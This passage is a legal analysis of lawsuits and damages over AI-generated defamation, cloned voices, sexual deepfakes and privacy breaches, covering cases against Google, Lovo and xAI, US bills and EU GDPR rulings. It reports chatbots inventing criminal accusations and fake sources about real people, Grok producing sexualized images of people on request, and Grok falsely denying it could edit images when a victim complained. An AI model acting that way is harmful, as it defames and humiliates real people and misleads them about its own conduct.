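In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Adams (2026) refused in July to dismiss a defamation claim by Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist. At that stage a judge must assume the claimant's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish any of them.

Starbuck says that he first complained in December 2023, when Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, tied him to a white supremacist. He posted on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, and asked for a retraction and correction. A Google employee contacted him the same day. Ten weeks later she wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had resigned. By then Google had merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini. Starbuck later sent letters dated 31 July and 12 August 2025, which reached Google's legal department.

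All 22 statements Starbuck is suing over came after those letters, between 14 August and 17 October 2025. Nine concerned sexual misconduct, including an accusation that he had raped a minor. Four placed him at the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Others described a criminal record, a fictitious ex-wife, and a guilty plea after he supposedly shot a man in the leg. Starbuck alleges that the AI also generated fake sources for its claims. Google does not contend that any of the statements are true.

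Google argued that Starbuck had failed to say who else read the statements. He had mentioned his children and colleagues, and two people who approached him in 2025. One asked whether the assault allegations were real, and the other believed he had taken part in the riot. When questioned, Google's AI had generated a figure of 2,843,917 unique users who had received its false statements about him, and Starbuck relied on that figure too. Google objected that he wanted the court to distrust everything the AI produced about him except this figure.

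Judge Adams accepted, for the time being, the AI's figure of 2.8 million people who had received something false about Starbuck. Under Delaware's standard, a claimant's success need only be "possible, not probable", and Adams thought it possible that the AI kept track of its users, had counted correctly, and had not produced the number because Starbuck manipulated it. If the figure is right, some of those people may have received the listed statements.

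The number is close to worthless as evidence. A chatbot has no obvious way to count the users of an entire service, and language models readily produce exact but baseless figures. But the ruling gives Starbuck access to discovery, and Google's own records are a far better source. The same complaint might not have reached discovery in federal court, where allegations must be plausible, a higher standard than Delaware's. Starbuck's lawyer conceded at the hearing that the two people who approached him would eventually have to be named and testify.

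To show actual malice, Starbuck again relied on the AI's own output, alleging that it admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but declined to dismiss it before discovery. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses this use of a chatbot's output as evidence against the company behind it. A model that fabricates details about a person, such as ex-wives, can just as easily fabricate a conspiracy, particularly when a user asks leading questions, so this "admission" seems unlikely to carry much weight at trial.

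The letters are better evidence. If Google's lawyers read in July that its AI was calling a named man a rapist, and nobody did anything, a jury could reasonably find recklessness. But neither side gave the judge copies, so the ruling rests on the possibility that the letters listed the same 22 statements. They may not have, since the statements kept changing. A company can know that its system has invented an assault conviction without knowing that it will invent a shooting in October. Starbuck will have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that particular people at Google knew or recklessly ignored what the system was producing. The judge did not decide whether the legal department counts among those responsible.

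The ruling on damages may help more people than the rest of the opinion. Google wanted the court to apply the law of Tennessee, where courts do not presume harm from defamation. Adams found that the choice of law made no difference, because Tennessee allows damages for humiliation or emotional distress without financial loss. Starbuck said he feared that someone would attack him or his family over crimes he did not commit. He said that the assassination of Charlie Kirk, another political commentator, had worsened those fears, and that someone had recently been arrested for threatening to kill Starbuck. A claimant who lost no income can therefore recover even where courts do not presume harm, if she proves distress and the other elements of her claim.

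### *Wolf River Electric v. Google*: cancelled contracts

Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, can identify readers who believed a false statement and took their business elsewhere. Its complaint in *LTL LED, LLC v. Google LLC* (2025) concerns AI Overviews containing the claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company for deceptive sales practices. He had never sued Wolf River, but he had sued other solar companies and lenders, and Google's system apparently confused them with it. The summaries cited news articles, customer reviews and an official announcement, none of which mentioned a lawsuit against the company. Google's search box also suggested "Wolf River Electric lawsuit" to anyone who began typing the company's name.

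The complaint lists the deals Wolf River lost over nine days in March 2025. One customer cancelled a $39,680 contract after he had "Googled" the company. Another turned down a $26,400 proposal. A third withdrew from a $150,000 contract even though Wolf River's chief executive had told him that the story was false. A non-profit pulled out of two projects worth about $174,000. The lost deals total roughly $390,000. In Futurism's *Pants on Fire*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh comments that many people who have been libeled struggle to find this kind of proof. Wolf River also probably isn't a public figure, so it would have to prove only negligence.

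The company wants far more than $390,000. In a letter it served with the complaint, it put its financial losses for 2024 at $24.7 million and also claimed presumed damages, without giving an amount for them. In June 2025 it estimated its total damages at between $110 million and $210 million. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* reproduces a federal judge's account of both figures. The June estimate presumably added losses from 2025 onwards and harm to the company's reputation, though the judge had no reason to itemize it.

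Neither sum follows from the cancellations in the complaint, which all date from March 2025 and so contribute nothing to the $24.7 million for 2024. The amounts listed for them are also contract prices, and a court would normally deduct what Wolf River saved by not buying and installing the panels. To recover anything like $24.7 million, the company would have to show from its sales records that many other customers stayed away, and that they did so because of Google rather than interest rates or a competitor. Economists often testify about such questions in commercial cases, so this is feasible, but the cancellations from nine days in March are only a start on that proof.

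Because of the letter, Google has already lost its attempt to keep the case in federal court, which large companies generally prefer. A defendant has 30 days to move a suitable case there from state court, and Google waited until June. In January 2026 the federal judge ruled that the $24.7 million figure had started the 30-day period in March, and sent the case back to Minnesota's courts. Google says that mistakes can happen with new technology and that it acted quickly to fix this one. PPC Land reported that a search in November 2025 still produced a summary about the attorney general's lawsuit.

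Money damages suit this injury, as they suit lost wages, because most of it was financial. The complaint also claims that the company suffered "humiliation and embarrassment", although a limited liability company has no feelings. Most of the injury Starbuck claims is not financial. His distress may be real and serious, but there is no invoice to show how much money would compensate him for it.

### Whether Section 230 covers generated text

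Google and other developers could avoid most of these damages if Section 230, which protects companies from liability for content that others supply, applied to what their AI systems write. *Are AI Overviews Creating New Risk of Libel for Search Engines?* (2024) explains that Section 230 already covers ordinary search results, so Google is not liable for linking to a libelous blog post.

The argument for protecting generated text under Section 230 is that a language model works from material other people wrote, in response to a user's prompt. Gray and Block (2024), in *Beyond the Search Bar*, point out that chatbots now serve as a kind of search engine, which blurs the line between services that supply links and services that create content. Courts have also protected automated editing. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a man sued Google because a search preview ran his name together with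 the words "indecency with a child", which came from an unrelated case on the same web page. A federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim.

But every word of that preview came from someone else's page. The statute does not protect anyone even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. Wolf River bases its case on this point, alleging that Google created the statements, that they appear only on Google's platform, and that the cited sources do not support them. If that is right, Google has no other author to name. Volokh takes the same side in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026), which discusses the Starbuck case. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) reports that a Munich court, applying German law, classed AI Overviews as Google's own content.

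Google did not rely on Section 230 when it asked the Delaware court to dismiss Starbuck's claim, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that AI output can be defamatory. This concedes nothing for later, but a company confident of its immunity would normally have raised it first. The argument against immunity seems much stronger than the argument for it when a system invents an accusation. It is weaker when a system accurately summarizes a libelous article, because the falsehood came from another author, and courts may well treat the two situations differently.

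### Whether a warning defeats the claim

Developers also rely on their disclaimers, arguing that nobody can reasonably treat an answer as fact after a warning that it may be wrong, and that a company that warns its users is not reckless about the truth. Both arguments helped OpenAI against Walters. By then, discovery had shown exactly what Riehl saw, including a message from ChatGPT that it could not open the link he had given it, so he had good reason to doubt the summary that followed.

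Google has had less success with its warnings so far because it has relied on them before anyone has established who saw them. Adams declined to consider them because nothing in the record showed what they said at the time or whether they appeared to people who searched for Starbuck. In Keene's case, Google pointed to a notice that AI "may include mistakes" and described its Overviews as starting points for research. According to Bot Mutiny, the judge ruled in September 2026 that part of the case could proceed, and treated the presence of the disclaimer as a disputed fact. Wolf River alleges that users could see the warning on Google's Overviews only if they clicked "Show more", and that it read "Generative AI is experimental. For legal advice, consult a professional." That wording would be of little use to a homeowner choosing a solar installer.

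A general warning ought to count for little even when everyone sees it, because it tells readers that some statements may be wrong but not which ones. A newspaper that printed such a notice on its front page every morning would still be liable for falsely calling a teacher a thief. Developers also advertise these products as a good way to find things out, and people evidently use them that way. Wolf River's customers cancelled rather than treating the summary as a starting point for research.

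### No award so far

As of early December 2026, no court in any country appears to have ordered a developer to pay damages for a hallucination about a person. Walters lost. Starbuck and Keene have survived motions to dismiss, at least in part, and Keene filed an amended complaint in October. There is little guidance on how much to award. Keene's amended complaint, for example, asks for at least $2.5 million on the first page and what looks like $250 million at the end.

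Two claimants outside the United States have facts that would solve some of these problems. Ashley MacIsaac, a fiddler from Nova Scotia, lost a concert in December 2025 after the First Nation hosting it saw an AI Overview that wrongly identified him as a sex offender. He is suing Google in Ontario and can name a reader who believed the statement and acted on it. Canadian courts presume harm in libel cases, and the Supreme Court of Canada has refused to adopt the actual malice rule, so his fame doesn't count against him as it would in the United States. The lost concert fee is a small part of the harm such an accusation can do to a performer, and a Canadian judge can compensate him for the rest without proof of other lost bookings.

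Dave Fanning, an Irish broadcaster, is suing Microsoft and an Indian news outlet in Ireland. Microsoft's MSN site carried an AI-generated article, with his photograph, which falsely reported that he was on trial for sexual misconduct. Because the article was a fixed page that anyone could open, he can prove publication just as he would against a newspaper.

Starbuck's settlement with Meta is the best-known case in which a plaintiff may have been paid. He had sued over false statements by Meta's AI, including that he took part in the January 6 riot. They settled in August 2025, and Meta took him on as an adviser on problems with its AI. No court could have ordered that, and the role may have been worth more to him than a modest award. But the settlement sets no precedent, and Meta probably would not have made the same offer to someone without a public profile. Nina Brown, a media law professor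 quoted by PPC Land, expects companies to settle whenever they look vulnerable. If she is right, the strongest claims will keep settling before judgment, and the published decisions will come from the weaker ones.

### Who can recover

A business in Wolf River's position has the best prospects under current American law. It keeps customer records, some customers say why they left, and it needs to prove only negligence. A prominent individual with a lawyer has a chance if he can show that he warned the AI company and that named people later saw the same falsehood. He must still prove actual malice, which most public figures who sue for defamation cannot do.

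Private people, unlike celebrities, don't have to prove actual malice to recover for a proven injury, but most of them will still recover nothing. A nurse might apply for thirty jobs, hear back from none of them, and then discover that a chatbot links her name to the death of a patient. She can't tell whether any of the hospitals asked the chatbot about her, because they won't say. A lawyer who works for a share of the award will see a case with no witness and no measurable loss. Her own distress on reading the answer doesn't make it defamation, which requires that someone else read the statement.

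If a chatbot has made false statements about someone, she may need the developer's logs to find out whether anyone else asked about her. If the developer has kept them, it could search for her name. That would mean looking through other people's private conversations, which is a good reason not to let anyone demand a search without justification. But in most American courts she cannot compel the search until she has filed a lawsuit and a judge has let it proceed, and she needs the results to know whether the lawsuit is worth filing.

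## Damages for sexual deepfakes and copied likenesses

Someone who finds a fake nude of herself circulating in her office has the picture and can probably name a colleague who saw it, evidence that victims of chatbot libel usually lack. It is harder to determine how much she should receive. A court can base damages on what the defendant would have had to pay for permission, or a jury can decide on a sum for her distress. Some legislatures have instead fixed a sum in advance.

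### What a face or a voice is worth

The singer Tom Waits refused on principle to do commercials. In 1988 Frito-Lay advertised Doritos on the radio with a singer who imitated his gravelly voice, and Waits sued. In *Waits v. Frito-Lay* (1992) a federal appeals court upheld $375,000 in compensatory damages and $2 million in punitive damages. The jury had awarded $200,000 of the compensation for his injured feelings, $100,000 for the market value of his services, and $75,000 for his goodwill and future publicity value.

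The $100,000 was partly a fiction, since Waits would not have accepted it. But other singers sell their voices to advertisers, so a jury can estimate what a star of his standing would charge. A company that used his voice without permission has little ground to object to paying that price.

Ordinary people can also recover money when a company uses their likenesses, but the amounts are small. Facebook once put users' names and photographs into advertisements that it showed to their friends. The class settlement in *Fraley v. Facebook*, which a judge approved in 2013, paid about $15 to each user who filed a claim. California's publicity statute sets a minimum of $750 for people who cannot prove a larger loss. Either sum might be fair for an unwanted appearance in an advertisement, but both are far too little for a teenager whose whole school has seen a fake nude of her.

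A private person therefore has to rely mostly on distress. She can call her therapist, parents and friends as witnesses, and the jury then sets the amount with little guidance. In 2023 a Texas jury awarded $1.2 billion, including $200 million for mental anguish, to a woman whose former boyfriend had posted intimate pictures of her. Her lawyer said she was unlikely to collect. Those pictures were real, but a jury would value the distress from a fake in the same way. Proving distress also exposes more of the victim's private life, because the defence can ask for her therapist's notes and suggest that something else made her ill.

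### *Lehrman v. Lovo*: a cloned voice

Voice actors have a going rate even though they are not famous. Judge Oetken's *Opinion and Order* (2025) describes two, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, who sold recordings to anonymous buyers on the freelance site Fiverr. Sage received $400 in 2019 for what the buyer called internal test scripts for radio advertisements. Lehrman received $1,200 in 2020, after the buyer promised to use his recordings only for research. According to the actors, the buyers were a founder and an employee of Lovo, a company that sells AI voices. The actors later heard a podcast whose narrator sounded exactly like Lehrman. Lovo was offering his voice to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and hers as "Sally Coleman".

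In July 2025 Oetken dismissed most of the trademark and copyright claims. He let the actors continue with claims for breach of contract and claims under consumer protection law and New York's privacy statute, which covers the commercial use of a person's voice. *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (2025), a legal blog's digest of the ruling, calls the decision a reminder to write proper contracts with non-employees.

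No court has put a value on Lehrman's claim, but the facts he alleges allow a rough estimate. The $1,200 is too low because it paid for research recordings, not for a voice that could read any script for years. Voice actors earn from hundreds to thousands of dollars a project, often with royalties on top. Kyle Snow was allegedly the software's default voice, and the actors estimate that thousands of projects may have used it. If 2,000 projects did, and Lehrman would have charged $500 for each, his lost fees would be $1 million.

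Lovo would reply that its customers came for the low price and that most would never have hired an actor. If one in twenty would have hired Lehrman, his loss falls to $50,000. An award based on Lovo's profits might be smaller still, since the company told the actors' lawyers that sales of the two voices were "negligible". Even with a market rate, the estimate of his loss can change by a factor of twenty depending on how many customers would have hired him, which neither side can easily prove.

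None of these figures covers the identity harm of losing control over one's voice. One of Lovo's founders had promoted cloning as a way to "make that voice say anything that you want". The New York statute allows damages for any injury the use caused, so a jury could award damages for that loss of control, as the Waits jury did. It could also award punitive damages if Lovo knew it had no consent.

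The actors may never get that far. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) told the court that the company had filed for Chapter 7 on 27 May. Under Chapter 7, a trustee sells what a company owns and divides the proceeds among its creditors, and the filing automatically halts lawsuits against the company. Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026) reports that Oetken paused the case the next day, less than three weeks before a hearing on another motion to dismiss. The case does not appear to have resumed.

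Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788, which can include little for the actors' claims. Lehrman and Sage sued on behalf of every actor whose voice Lovo used without permission, and Lovo had advertised that it built its software from "1000s of voices". Divided among a thousand actors, the assets come to $245 each, less than Lovo originally paid Sage. Even if Lehrman and Sage were the only people with a claim, they could receive at most about $120,000 each, before the trustee and the lawyers were paid. Insurance could increase these amounts if Lovo had a policy that covers these claims.

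### A fake nude of a school student

Suppose a boy copies a holiday photograph from the Instagram account of a 15-year-old classmate, runs it through an app that makes people in photos appear nude, and sends the result to thirty others at their school. She has lost no licence fee, because nobody may lawfully sell such a picture of a child. Her parents spend $6,000 on therapy and $2,000 on moving her to another school, and these costs are easy to prove. A jury might award $20,000 or $2 million for her distress, and a lawyer deciding whether to take the case has no good way to predict the amount.

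Congress has fixed sums for some injuries of this kind and is considering others.

| Law or bill | Position in early December 2026 | What it covers | Fixed sum | Whom a victim can sue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 U.S.C. § 6851 | In force since October 2022 | Intimate images, with no mention of synthetic ones | $150,000 | A person who disclosed the image, knowing of or recklessly ignoring the lack of consent |
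| 18 U.S.C. § 2255 | In force | Injuries to minors from certain federal sex crimes, including some involving altered images | $150,000 | Whoever committed the crime |
| DEFIANCE Act | Passed the Senate in January 2026, no vote in the House | Sexually explicit deepfakes | $150,000, or $250,000 if linked to sexual assault, stalking or harassment | Anyone who knowingly made or shared the image, asked for and received it, or kept it in order to share it |
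| NO FAKES Act | Approved by a Senate committee in June 2026, blocked on the Senate floor in September | Digital replicas of a voice or likeness, sexual or not | As introduced in 2025, $5,000 per work from an individual and up to $750,000 per work from an online service | People who publish replicas, some platforms, and makers of tools designed mainly to produce unauthorized ones |

Under the first three, a victim can claim her actual losses instead of the fixed sum. Under the NO FAKES Act, she would receive whichever is greater.

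Congress wrote § 6851 with real photographs in mind, so the student would have to persuade a judge that a fake nude is an intimate image of her. She may have a better claim as a minor, because federal law treats a picture as child pornography if someone has altered it so that an identifiable minor appears to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A victim of that crime who suffers injury can collect $150,000 under § 2255. However, nudity alone does not always count as sexually explicit conduct, and an adult could not use that law.

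The DEFIANCE Act would fill the gap. According to Semblen's bill tracker, *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a victim could sue even if the image was labeled as fake. She would have ten years from discovering the image or turning 18, whichever came later. A judge could let her use a pseudonym, order the defendant to delete the images, and add punitive damages and legal fees. The Senate passed an earlier version in 2024, but the House let it lapse. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026) reports that Hilton, who says there are more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her online, went back to Congress on 17 November to ask for a vote. If the House does not vote before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the Senate will have to start again.

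The NO FAKES Act has made less progress. It would give everyone a federal right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, and would let record companies enforce that right for singers under exclusive contract with them. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill on 18 June, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Marsha Blackburn, one of its sponsors, tried to advance it on the Senate floor on 30 September, but her fellow Republican Ted Cruz blocked her, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). This bill too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

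If the DEFIANCE Act were law, the student would have to prove that the picture showed her, that the boy knowingly made or shared it, and that he knew or ignored that she had not agreed. She would then be entitled to $150,000 without calling a therapist to testify, so a lawyer could estimate the claim's value at their first meeting.

Fixing the amount makes the award certain, but it also means the award does not vary with fault. A friend who forwarded the picture once, knowing what it was, could owe the same $150,000 as the boy who made it or a man who runs a website full of such images. Some judges will probably be reluctant to enter a judgment that large against a 14-year-old.

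### Defendants who cannot be found or cannot pay

A boy who makes a fake nude of a classmate may not have the money to pay damages. Many states make parents pay for a child's deliberate wrongs only up to a low cap, and household insurance usually excludes deliberate harm. The classmate might recover more from the company behind the app he used, if she can find it. In October 2025, a 17-year-old from New Jersey sued the operator of ClothOff, an app that she says a classmate used to make a fake nude of her when she was 14. The company is registered in the British Virgin Islands, and her lawyers believe that a brother and sister in Belarus run it. Months after filing, her lawyers were still trying to serve the company.

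A government can better afford a long legal case than a teenager can. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, pursued Anthony Rotondo for about two years over deepfake pornography of well-known Australian women he had posted online. In September 2025 the Federal Court ordered him to pay a penalty of A$343,500, plus the regulator's costs. Under Australian law, a civil penalty is a debt to the Commonwealth, so none of it goes to the women in the pictures. If one of them sued him herself, she would have to try to collect from a man who already owed the government a large sum.

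Minnesota's penalties target the companies that supply the tools. Since 1 August, the state has banned apps and websites that let users make non-consensual sexual images, with fines of $500,000 (TechSpot, *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps*, 2026). xAI asked a federal court to block the law, with the US Justice Department's support, but Judge Donovan Frank refused in September. Frank noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images (Klasfeld, *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, 2026).

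### The lawsuits against xAI

A victim who sues xAI itself has a defendant that is easy to find and able to pay damages. The company has been part of SpaceX since February 2026 and has been called SpaceXAI since July.

The main case began on 23 January 2026 in a federal court in California. Its lead plaintiff, a woman from South Carolina, had posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on X. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted a version showing her in a revealing bikini. Hendrix (2026) sets out her allegations in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*. The image stayed up for three days with no label marking it as AI-generated, and more than a hundred people viewed it. X refused to remove it. She panicked that her employer or colleagues would see it and assume she had taken it herself. When she complained to Grok, it generated an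 apology and a denial that it could edit images at all.

She made eleven claims, including product liability, negligence, public nuisance, invasion of privacy, defamation and unfair business practices. She mainly argues that xAI left out industry-standard safeguards. She cites published instructions for Grok that placed "no restrictions on adult sexual content" unless a stated policy said otherwise. She also alleges that when the scandal broke, xAI chose to profit from it by limiting the feature on X to paying users.

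Three more people have since joined her. KQED's *Elon Musk's AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026) describes a woman from Ohio who found at least six altered images of herself, and a man from New Jersey who had posted a shirtless photograph. As far as the court papers show, the fourth plaintiff does not use X. She alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a child, and the authorities have arrested him. Those images never appeared on X, so her complaint is entirely about their creation.

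Three teenagers from Tennessee brought a separate suit in California in March 2026. They allege that someone used xAI's technology to turn ordinary photographs of them as minors into sexual images. Because they were minors in the photographs, they may be able to recover the $150,000 under § 2255, but only if they prove that the company itself committed one of the listed crimes. This is much harder than proving that the person who typed the prompts committed one.

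Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Elon Musk, sued xAI under her own name in New York in January 2026. She alleges that Grok produced sexualized images of her at users' request, including one made from a photograph of her at 14. xAI moved her case to federal court and sued her in Texas, arguing that X's terms of service required her to bring any claim there.

Another named plaintiff, MuslimGirl.com founder Amani Al-Khatahtbeh, sued xAI on 18 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *Al-Khatahtbeh Sues xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026), she alleges that Grok responded to users by posting pictures of her in bikinis and lingerie, including one that removed her hijab and others with a slur written across her forehead. She says that when she reported the images, X at first hid them from her but left them visible to everyone else.

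Her case shows how poorly a fixed sum can fit the injury. Section 6851 defines an intimate image by exposed body parts and sexual acts, and the DEFIANCE Act builds on that definition. A picture of a woman in a bikini probably falls outside both, and so does a picture that removes only her hijab, which may be the one that hurts her most. If so, she and the lead plaintiff in the class action would have to prove their distress whether or not the House passes the Act. That would be a particular problem for the class action, because members' claims must have enough in common for a judge to certify a class, and distress differs from one person to the next.

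xAI has fought hard over procedure. It wanted the class action plaintiffs to give their real names. Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* reports that in late July a federal judge refused, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable. Had xAI won, each of them would have had to choose between dropping the claim and attaching her name permanently to the pictures. Some would surely have dropped it.

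xAI also asked to move the case to Texas. Since November 2024, X's terms have required users to sue in a federal district in northern Texas that does not include the town where X has its headquarters. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted by KQED, calls this "a form of judge shopping". xAI argued that the three plaintiffs who use X had each clicked "Got it" twice on notices about new terms and kept using their accounts. Their lawyers replied that xAI had produced no screenshot of the sign-up screens and had changed its terms during the lawsuit. The man from New Jersey had joined in 2009, when the terms did not bind users to later versions. Three judges in the same California district had already enforced the Texas clause, but in late September Judge P. Casey Pitts declined to transfer the case or pause it during related criminal proceedings, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit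 Paused Or Transferred* reports.

Those terms may affect more than where a case is heard. For years they have also capped what X and its affiliates owe a user at $100 or the amount the user paid in the previous six months, whichever is greater. California courts generally won't let a company use a contract to avoid liability for harm it causes wilfully, so the cap may well fail there. But a plaintiff who never joined X doesn't need to challenge the cap.

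As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether xAI is liable for any of these images, or whether Section 230 protects a company whose system makes a picture at a user's request.

### A publicity claim or a privacy claim

The eleven claims in the class action partly reflect a disagreement about what kind of wrong a deepfake is. Goodyear favours the right of publicity, which some courts exempt from Section 230. In New York, the student's claim against a boy who shared a picture for fun would fail because the student would have to show commercial use. Commercial use should be much easier to show against xAI, particularly for images made after the company restricted the feature to subscribers.

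Keren-Paz, who writes mainly about English law, prefers privacy claims to defamation claims, though he would let a victim bring both as long as she did not recover twice for the same harm. To win in defamation, she must show that the picture would lower her in the eyes of right-thinking people, and he thinks the law should avoid endorsing that idea. Privacy damages could also cover any harm to her reputation. He would hold people liable for distributing, hosting or viewing the images. He is more lenient about a fake that its maker keeps for himself, although he sees a good case for liability if the victim finds out. The DEFIANCE Act does not make this distinction, so a boy who made a picture and never showed it to anyone could still owe $150,000.

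Rothman sorts deepfakes into four groups, unauthorized, authorized, deceptively authorized and fictional, based on whether the person shown agreed and whether the public will mistake the fake for a real recording. The student's picture is plainly unauthorized. Lehrman's clone is harder to classify because Lovo insisted that it had permission, and Oetken observed that the only plausible source of that permission was Fiverr's standard terms. Rothman would call consent of that kind deceptive, and she criticizes recent legislation for encouraging it. When people can sign away a publicity right, how well it protects them depends on their contracts, which most freelancers don't get to negotiate.

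The choice between a publicity claim and a privacy claim seems to have less effect on whether damages cover a market fee or distress than on whether the claim survives. In *Waits*, a publicity case, more than half of the plaintiff's compensation was for his feelings. American courts usually limit the tort of disclosing private facts to true information, so a deepfake victim suing for privacy often has to plead false light. Texas does not recognize false light, and X's terms choose both Texas law and Texas courts.

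## Compensation, fines and deletion orders under privacy law

European claimants can avoid much of this argument about which wrong to plead. Article 82 of the GDPR gives anyone who suffers "material or non-material damage" from a breach of the regulation a right to compensation from the organization that decided how to use the data. Names and recognizable pictures are personal data, so a claim could concern a deepfake or an invented criminal conviction. Most of the thousands of cases decided so far are about leaked phone numbers, advertising profiles and misdirected messages, but they show roughly how much courts award for an injury that cost the victim no money.

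### What counts as damage in Europe

From 2017, Austria's postal company, Österreichische Post, used an algorithm to guess people's political sympathies so that it could sell lists of addresses to advertisers. It inferred that one man had a strong affinity with a particular party. The company never passed this guess to anyone, but he was offended and felt exposed, and he sued for €1,000. In *Österreichische Post* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a breach of the GDPR entitles a claimant to money only if the claimant shows that it caused damage. The court rejected the Austrian courts' requirement that the damage reach a minimum level of seriousness. National courts decide how much to award under their own rules. The amount must compensate the claimant in full but doesn't need to include punitive damages.

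A scholar like Varuhas would treat the breach itself as the loss. The Court rejects that view, but its later rulings come close to it in practice, because they accept that losing control over one's data can be damage, however slight, if the claimant shows that she suffered it.

The Court considered hurt feelings in a case about a job application. An employee of Quirin Privatbank, a German bank, meant to tell an applicant that the bank could not meet his salary expectations, but sent the message to one of his former colleagues instead. The applicant said he felt humiliated and feared that others in the industry would find out. The first court awarded him €1,000 and ordered the bank not to do it again. An appeal court upheld the order but overturned the award because it did not regard humiliation as damage.

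The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected that reasoning in *IP v Quirin Privatbank AG* (2025). It held that fear and annoyance count as damage if the claimant proves that the breach caused them. If he has not asked for erasure, the GDPR gives him no right to an order against future breaches, although national law may. German law had allowed judges to reduce damages when a claimant also obtained such an order. The Court ruled this out for GDPR claims because an injunction prevents further harm but does not remedy harm already suffered.

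It also held that the seriousness of the company's fault cannot affect the sum, since Article 82 exists to compensate and not to punish. Article 82 therefore fits poorly with Hershovitz's view of damages as a public statement, because a company that exposed someone on purpose owes the same as one that did it by accident, if the victim suffers equally. Fault could still influence the award indirectly, since a victim may well suffer more when she knows the exposure was deliberate.

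In October 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that an apology alone can be enough compensation if it fully compensates for the damage. Latvia's consumer protection agency had made a video warning people about dishonest used-car sellers, and its main character imitated a well-known motoring journalist. The journalist objected and wanted an apology and €2,000, according to Härting's *ECJ apology as compensation for damages*, a law firm's summary of the case. A regional court ordered only the apology, partly because the agency had meant well. The Court of Justice ruled that the agency's good intentions were irrelevant.

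Two months later the Supreme Court of Latvia (2025) annulled the part of the judgment on compensation and sent the case back. The judges did not understand how the regional court could call the breach minor when the agency had deliberately used an image the journalist had spent years building. They added that a person's reputation depends partly on people who watch a video carelessly and miss its point. The same reasoning would help the victim of a deepfake with a small "AI-generated" label. The journalist appealed even after getting an apology, although many of the Iowa libel plaintiffs said an apology would have satisfied them.

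### What European courts pay

In April 2021, data on more than 500 million Facebook users appeared online. Strangers had collected it by entering phone numbers into a search function that, by default, led to the owner's profile even if the number was hidden. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in November 2024 that losing control of the data was damage in itself, even if no one misused it. According to the law firm DLA Piper, the court suggested about €100 for the claimant. The court told judges to consider how sensitive the data was, what it is normally used for, the kind of control lost, whether the person could regain it, and any psychological harm.

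Reuters' *Facebook users in Germany can seek compensation for 2018–2019 data misuse* (2024) reports that the Facebook data leak affected about six million people in Germany. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) calculates that they could together claim €600 million, plus legal costs. Most will never sue on their own, but a consumer federation has brought a collective case seeking €100 each, and up to €600 for people whose more sensitive details leaked. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg's *Facebook-Datenleck* (2026) reports that settlement talks failed this year and that the Hamburg court has paused the case to refer procedural questions to the Court of Justice.

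Other awards are mostly in the hundreds of euros. In 2025 the EU's General Court ordered the European Commission to pay a man €400 for unlawfully sending his data to the United States. Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg* lists the ruling as under appeal. Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg reports that a Munich appeal court put compensation for Meta's tracking of people across other websites at €250 to €700. A lower court in Leipzig had earlier awarded €5,000 over the same tracking tools, according to the law firm Kanzlei Plutte.

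Even a successful claimant can lose money. The OLG Oldenburg (2024), a German appeal court, awarded a man €250 plus €65.03 for lawyers' letters, but ordered him to pay the costs of the lawsuit. German courts divide costs according to how much of the claim succeeded, so he had presumably asked for far more than he won.

Under the German court's criteria, damages should be much higher for a sexual deepfake than for a phone number. The subject is highly sensitive, and the victim can't change her face as she could her number. A Romanian case gives some idea of how much higher. Someone used a woman's photographs and phone number in a false advertisement for sexual services on an online marketplace. The operator removed it within an hour, but other sites had already copied it. A local court awarded her €7,000, but another court later reversed the award. In December 2025 the Court of Justice ruled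 that the operator was responsible under the GDPR, even though it was not the source of the data, as Agence Europe's *CJEU rules that an advertising website can be held responsible* notes. *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (Woods, 2025) examines how the ruling limits the immunity that European law gives to sites hosting other people's content. In the United States, Section 230 would probably have barred her claim against the marketplace.

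### Fixed sums in Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 lets people claim fixed sums without proving how much they suffered. It requires companies to get written consent before they collect fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of facial geometry. If a company collects someone's data without consent, that person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. In 2019 the state's supreme court held that claimants need not show any harm beyond the violation.

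In 2023 the same court ruled that a company violates the Act every time it scans someone. The defendant, the hamburger chain White Castle, had employees scan their fingerprints to see their pay stubs, and it estimated that it could owe $17 billion. In August 2024 the legislature amended the Act so that a person can recover only once for repeated scans of the same feature by the same method. At $1,000 a scan, an employee who scanned a finger twice a day, 250 days a year, for five years could have sought $2.5 million before the amendment but can now seek only $1,000.

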